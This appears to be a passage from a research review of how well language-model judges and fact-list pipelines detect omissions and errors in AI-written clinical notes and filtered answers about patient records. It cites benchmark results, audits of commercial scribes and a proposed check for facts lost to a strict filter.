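High agreement with clinicians on other medical tasks doesn't establish how well such a judge would work as a filter. *Artificial Authority*, a review of model judges in healthcare, describes one that rated whole summaries of patient records much as clinicians did, in 22 seconds instead of about ten minutes. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, a study of patients' questions about surgery, reports 93.1% agreement between a model and physicians, and no general tendency for the model to be harsher or more lenient. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average score, but both kinds add to a filter's total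 errors.

A blind review of rejected claims would measure false rejections directly, but it needs a larger sample than the 40 rejected pairs here. Four to six errors among 40 are compatible with a true error rate from about 4% to 29%. With 400 rejected claims and the same proportion of errors, the range would narrow to roughly 7% to 19%. One clinician could label 400 claims in about 17 hours, at two and a half minutes per claim.

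## Planted omissions and audits of AI-written clinical notes

Reviewers can do a blind review of rejected claims only if someone has saved them, because the finished answer doesn't include them. Running the strict filter again won't detect omissions, since it checks only the statements in the answer. In the ERCP case, it passes all six claims it kept the first time, although the answer no longer gives the reasons the patient asked for.

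The most detailed evidence on detecting omissions comes from notes that AI "scribes" draft from conversations between doctor and patient. The source is a transcript instead of a record, and the note has to cover the whole visit, while an answer only has to cover what the question calls for. The error rates below therefore don't apply to answers about records. The checking problem is the same, however, because a model that compares statements with a source has no statement to check when the note or answer omits a fact.

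### A benchmark of planted omissions

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, built 500 pairs of notes from recorded, simulated and invented consultations. Each pair has a complete note and a copy with one planted error. The error is a missing fact in 298 pairs and an added or altered fact in the other 202. They did the work at Composo, a commercial developer of evaluation tools, and they designed one of the two methods they recommend. They released the pairs, prompts and verdicts.

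Clinicians had already written notes for 98 of these consultations, but every note differed from its transcript in important ways, 7 to 11 times on average. The team therefore had a model list the facts in each transcript, checked the list with further model calls, and repaired the notes to match it. Removing facts was also difficult because about a third of them appeared more than once in a note. Only 71 of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact passed verification.

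The team then tested judges, which are language models that read the transcript and rate the note. The main measure, paired discrimination, is how often a judge rates the flawed note below the complete version. Ties count half, so guessing gives 0.5. The eight designs combined three choices: whether the judge checks only that the transcript supports the note or also that nothing important is missing, whether it gives a yes-or-no answer or a score, and whether it runs once or eight times. The designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions.

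The four designs that check only whether claims are supported, which are the closest to a claim filter, scored 0.50 to 0.58 on omissions. Also asking about missing content raised the range only to 0.54 to 0.63.

In practice, the judge has no complete version of the note for comparison, so it has to decide from one note. Two designs flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with an omission, but also 32% of the complete ones. The scored design with the best discrimination flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of complete notes, a difference that could be chance. Rewording the instructions helped little. In a separate judge that Composo uses in production, an explicit instruction to report omissions raised detection from 13.1% to 25.6%, but the judge still flagged 12.1% of complete notes.

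These figures are for one family of models, answering without reasoning first. When allowed to reason, one design improved from 0.57 to 0.67 on a subset of the pairs. A judge from Google's Gemini family had the same gap between the two kinds of error, but in one design it caught about 20% of omissions while flagging at most 3.6% of complete notes. So how badly a simple judge does on single notes depends on the model.

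Human reviewers may not have this gap. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients' portal messages. Such replies are closer to answers about records than scribe notes are. The physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors, but they caught omissions about as often as objective errors.

### Checking a note against a list of facts

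Two methods did better, and both replace the open question of whether anything is missing with many closed ones. Fox and colleagues' pipeline works like this:

1. A model extracts about 39 facts from the transcript without seeing the note.
2. An audit step removes duplicate and unsupported facts and grades the others by how much their loss would matter.
3. A model decides whether the note contains each fact fully, partly or not at all.
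4. The pipeline flags the note if a fact graded critical is absent.

In the second method, a model does the listing and checking in a single call, in which it can also reason. An automatic optimiser wrote the prompt. The model scores the note out of 10, and any score below 10 counts as a flag. The rates in the table are based on the majority result of three runs.

| Method | Paired discrimination, added or altered content | Paired discrimination, omissions | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged |
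|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge checks support only, yes or no, one run | 0.88 | 0.50 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Judge checks support and completeness, score, eight runs | 0.94 | 0.63 | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Pipeline | 0.66 | 0.80 | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Single call | 0.98 | 0.67 | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The single call caught 108 of the 293 omissions, and the pipeline caught 72. The single call also flagged seven of the 112 complete notes, compared with three for the pipeline, but a difference of four notes is too small to show that the pipeline raises fewer false alarms. The pipeline names the missing fact, so a clinician knows what to look for, while the single call gives only a score. The pipeline costs about $0.45 a note, roughly ten times as much as one run of the single call.

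Suppose 150 of 1,000 notes lack a fact they should contain. At these rates, both methods would miss most of the 150. The pipeline would find 37 and wrongly flag 23 complete notes. The single call would find 55 and wrongly flag 53, so nearly half its flags would be false.

The pipeline scores low on added content because an invented statement doesn't remove any fact from the list. A fact list therefore can't replace a claim filter, and a system needs both checks to catch omissions and invented statements.

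The list alone accounts for only part of the improvement. On a subset of the pairs, an ordinary judge scored 0.57 on omissions. It scored 0.63 when its prompt included the pipeline's list but it still gave only one overall score. A simpler version of the pipeline, which judges each fact separately, scored 0.79.

Averaging these verdicts loses much of the benefit, because one missing fact among 38 lowers coverage by only 2.6 percentage points, whether it is a minor detail or a key finding like the ejection fraction in Case 4. The pipeline caught 7.6% of omissions in the subset with a cut-off on average coverage, and 20.6% with the rule about critical facts, at the same rate of false alarms.

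The rule depends on the severity grades, which are uncertain. A physician co-author regraded ten of the missing facts that had triggered it. Without seeing the pipeline's grades, the physician rated only one fact critical, but raised that to six after reconsidering with more context. All ten were clinically relevant. Including facts from the next grade down would raise detection to 59.0%, but the pipeline would then flag 35.7% of complete notes, because good notes also omit some facts.

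The pipeline may also have an advantage on this benchmark because it lists facts with the same model, and in much the same way, as the team did when building the notes. However, a simpler method that used different prompts and had the judge model extract the facts did about as well in paired discrimination, so the advantage is less likely to explain the whole result.

### Facts that remain elsewhere in the note

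Both methods miss nearly all omissions where the main statement of a fact is gone but the note repeats the fact elsewhere. For example, a finding may be missing from the examination section but still appear in the doctor's impression. The pipeline caught none of the 57 omissions of this kind, and the single call caught four. In 55 of 61 such pairs across the whole benchmark, the remaining statement was under a different heading.

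A fact's placement matters much more in a long note, where a clinician may read only the section on allergies or the plan, than in a 75-word answer without headings, where the reader will see it anyway.

A third kind of omission, used in 86 pairs, left only a fragment of the fact or a neighbouring detail. The single call caught 27.9% of these, compared with 53.3% of complete removals. These partial omissions are more relevant to filtered answers because a strict filter can leave the same kind of gap, for example by keeping the second ERCP but deleting the reason for it.

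### An audit of three products

In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, which produced 565 notes. Claude Opus 5 searched each note twelve times and proposed 13,678 errors, of which it rated 5,898 important enough to pass on. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then tried to refute each of these and rejected it if they had any defensible reason to. A third model settled disagreements. The panel confirmed 618 findings, and 177 notes (31.3%) had at least one confirmed finding. Access to patient records, which the products lacked, could have prevented some errors. Excluding invented identities and dates, the rate is 24.8%.

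The panel confirmed 78 of the 1,284 candidate omissions (6.1%), compared with 24.6% of candidate fabrications and 32.2% of candidate wrong doses and measurements. A reviewer can settle whether a dose is wrong by checking the transcript, but confirming an omission requires judging whether the note should have included the fact. A model instructed to refute candidates can often argue that the fact wasn't needed. Making an audit stricter therefore lowers the number of omissions it measures, even though a stricter filter can increase the number that actually occur.

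To measure the effect of strictness, the team had Claude Opus 5 review 1,295 of the candidates again with a lenient instruction to keep a finding if a reasonable reviewer would want it corrected. The share confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Confirmed omissions rose from about 32 under the strict panel to about 290 under the lenient review, based on the published percentages. Confirmed errors of all kinds rose from 134 to 1,023, and the share of notes with a confirmed error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%.

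Neither count is correct. GPT-5.5 examined 40 omissions that the panel had rejected and found that 26 were unimportant or not required in such a note, ten involved facts stated elsewhere in the note, three were wrongly rejected and one had no basis in the transcript. A physician among the authors reviewed ten of the rejections and agreed with the eight they felt able to judge. But two clinicians, one from outside the study, reviewed 13 rejected candidate errors of various kinds that the panel had rated important, and judged all 13 to be real errors.

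The same uncertainty affects a test of the two detection methods on 261 of these notes, 87 of which had a confirmed omission. The pipeline flagged 51.7% of those 87 and 22.4% of the notes without any confirmed error. The single call flagged 85.1% and 44.2%, respectively. Some of these false alarms may be omissions that the strict panel didn't count. Fox and colleagues then used the real notes to reset the single call's threshold, but not the pipeline's. With the new threshold, the single call caught 32.2% of the omissions with 5.2% false alarms.

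### Omissions in human audits

When people audited the notes, most of the errors they found were omissions. Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, had medical residents read scripts of real visits aloud to two commercial products and then check the notes for errors. Omissions were 83% of the errors for one product and 54% for the other. Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, found that omissions were 76.3% of the errors across five platforms. Kernberg, Gold and Mohan (2024), in *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings*, found that they were 86.3% of the errors in notes ChatGPT-4 wrote from transcripts.

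The last two figures are not independent, because both teams used the same 14 simulated visits and scored the notes against lists of key elements. Reviewers with such a list check for every missing element, but the list can't include every possible fabrication, so this method probably raises the share of errors that are omissions. In the audit of three products, omissions were only 23.1% of confirmed errors. Omissions would have been the largest group if the panel had confirmed candidate omissions at the same rate as candidate fabrications.

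The figures are closer when counted per note. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), physicians checked 356 AI drafts from their own clinics and found omissions in 18% and hallucinations in 11.5%. In the audit of three products, 15.4% of notes had a confirmed omission. Rates per sentence are harder to compare. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) cites an omission rate of 3.45% and a hallucination rate of 1.47% from an earlier evaluation, but according to Fox and colleagues, the omission rate is a share of transcript sentences and the hallucination rate is a share of note sentences.

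Omissions are sometimes a minority of errors. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* describes a scribe that also received video of simulated medication histories. The scribe made 46 errors in 2,160 data points, and only ten were omissions.

These audits also give a rough idea of how harmful omissions are, which matters when setting a filter's threshold. Physicians rated seven of the 64 omissions in the clinic drafts (11%) as a serious risk if left uncorrected, compared with nine of the 41 hallucinations (22%). Anderson and colleagues found that nine of the 13 most severe errors involved omissions, a little below the share among all errors. In one case, two platforms left out a pregnant patient's aspirin allergy. The numbers are small, and omitting something from a note isn't the same as omitting it from an answer, but the audits offer little support for a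 threshold as strict as Neural's 0.9.

Biro and colleagues suggest that clinicians may find omissions especially hard to spot, because they have to remember what is missing instead of recognising a mistake on the page. A clinician checking a drafted reply to a patient may never have met them and would have to search the record.

### A fact list for a filtered answer

A list of facts could show what a filter has removed from an answer about a record. None of these studies has tested this, but the procedure could be as follows:

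1. A model reads the question and the record, but not the answer, and lists the facts the question calls for, each with its source sentence and a grade for importance.
2. A second call checks whether each fact is in the answer before filtering, and again afterwards.
3. A fact that is present before and absent afterwards is a loss caused by the filter. A fact that is absent both times is an omission by the model that wrote the answer.
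4. If an important fact is missing, the system sends it back with its source sentence for a rewrite, or shows it to the clinician.

The table applies this by hand to the clinician's answer in the ERCP case, using the filter's results from earlier.

| Fact | Source sentence | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stent was there to drain an obstruction caused by stones and sludge | 1 | Present | Present |
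| The patient had a second ERCP | 5 | Present | Present |
| The reason was that liver tests and bilirubin kept rising | 5 | Present, as "no improvement in liver function" | Absent |
| Stones and sludge had blocked the stent | 6 | Present | Present |
| Doctors cut the sphincter and removed the stones and the stent | 7 | Present | Present |

The check identifies the missing reason and the sentence it comes from, so a rewrite could restore the reason in words that the strict filter accepts.

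This works only if the second step is more lenient than the filter. If the check also banned inference, it would not match "no improvement in liver function" to the rising test values. It would mark the fact as absent even before filtering, and wrongly attribute the loss to the answer's author. The list must also include the procedure and its reason as separate facts. If they were one fact, the check could mark it as partly present, and a rule that counts only absent facts would miss the loss.

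The check would miss some losses. The excerpt doesn't state why doctors recommended ERCP, so a list of explicit facts wouldn't include the reason, and the check couldn't report that the filter had deleted it. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* describes the same limit for therapists' notes, where a checklist built from the transcript can't include what the therapist saw or measured but didn't mention. Extraction can also miss explicit facts, as GPT-4o did with discharge summaries.

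The closest test on hospital records looks for missing source sentences rather than missing facts. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, had Llama 3.3 summarise hospital stays, then used a system that displays source sentences that seem important but are missing from the summary. They set the system to miss at most 15% of the important omissions on average. In one set of MIMIC records it found 89.5% of them, but it displayed 71 sentences per document, or 62% of the source, which would save a clinician little reading.

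This is partly because the model that labelled the data counted almost half of all source sentences as important omissions. The list of important sentences should be much shorter when there is a specific question to answer. In ArchEHR-QA, for example, only about a quarter of the sentences are essential.

Bedi and colleagues also had three clinicians do 75 reviews, about half of them with the system's help. Without it, the clinicians highlighted 50.4% of the omissions. With it, either the clinician or the system marked 79.0% in the same amount of time, but this figure includes sentences that the system displayed and the clinician ignored. The clinicians themselves highlighted 60.3% when they had the system's help, and the increase from 50.4% could be due to chance. An automatic check of the edited summaries found that omissions fell by similar amounts with and without the system.

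Deciding what a question calls for may be the hardest part. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) compared models with clinicians on whether medical chatbots' answers to patients were complete, and the models did little better than chance. When a model and a clinician agreed that an answer was incomplete, they named the same main omission only 24.6% of the time. For a first test, clinicians should therefore write the lists of what each question calls for, as they did for the required findings in CliniCARE-Bench.

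Such a test could start with the clinicians' answers in ArchEHR-QA. Researchers would delete one listed fact from each answer, confirm that it is gone, and measure how often the check detects the omission and how often it wrongly flags the unchanged answers. They could then run a filter at several levels of strictness on answers written by models, and count the unsupported claims it leaves in and the listed facts it removes. With all 167 cases, a measured false-alarm rate of 3% would have an uncertainty range of about 1% to 7%.
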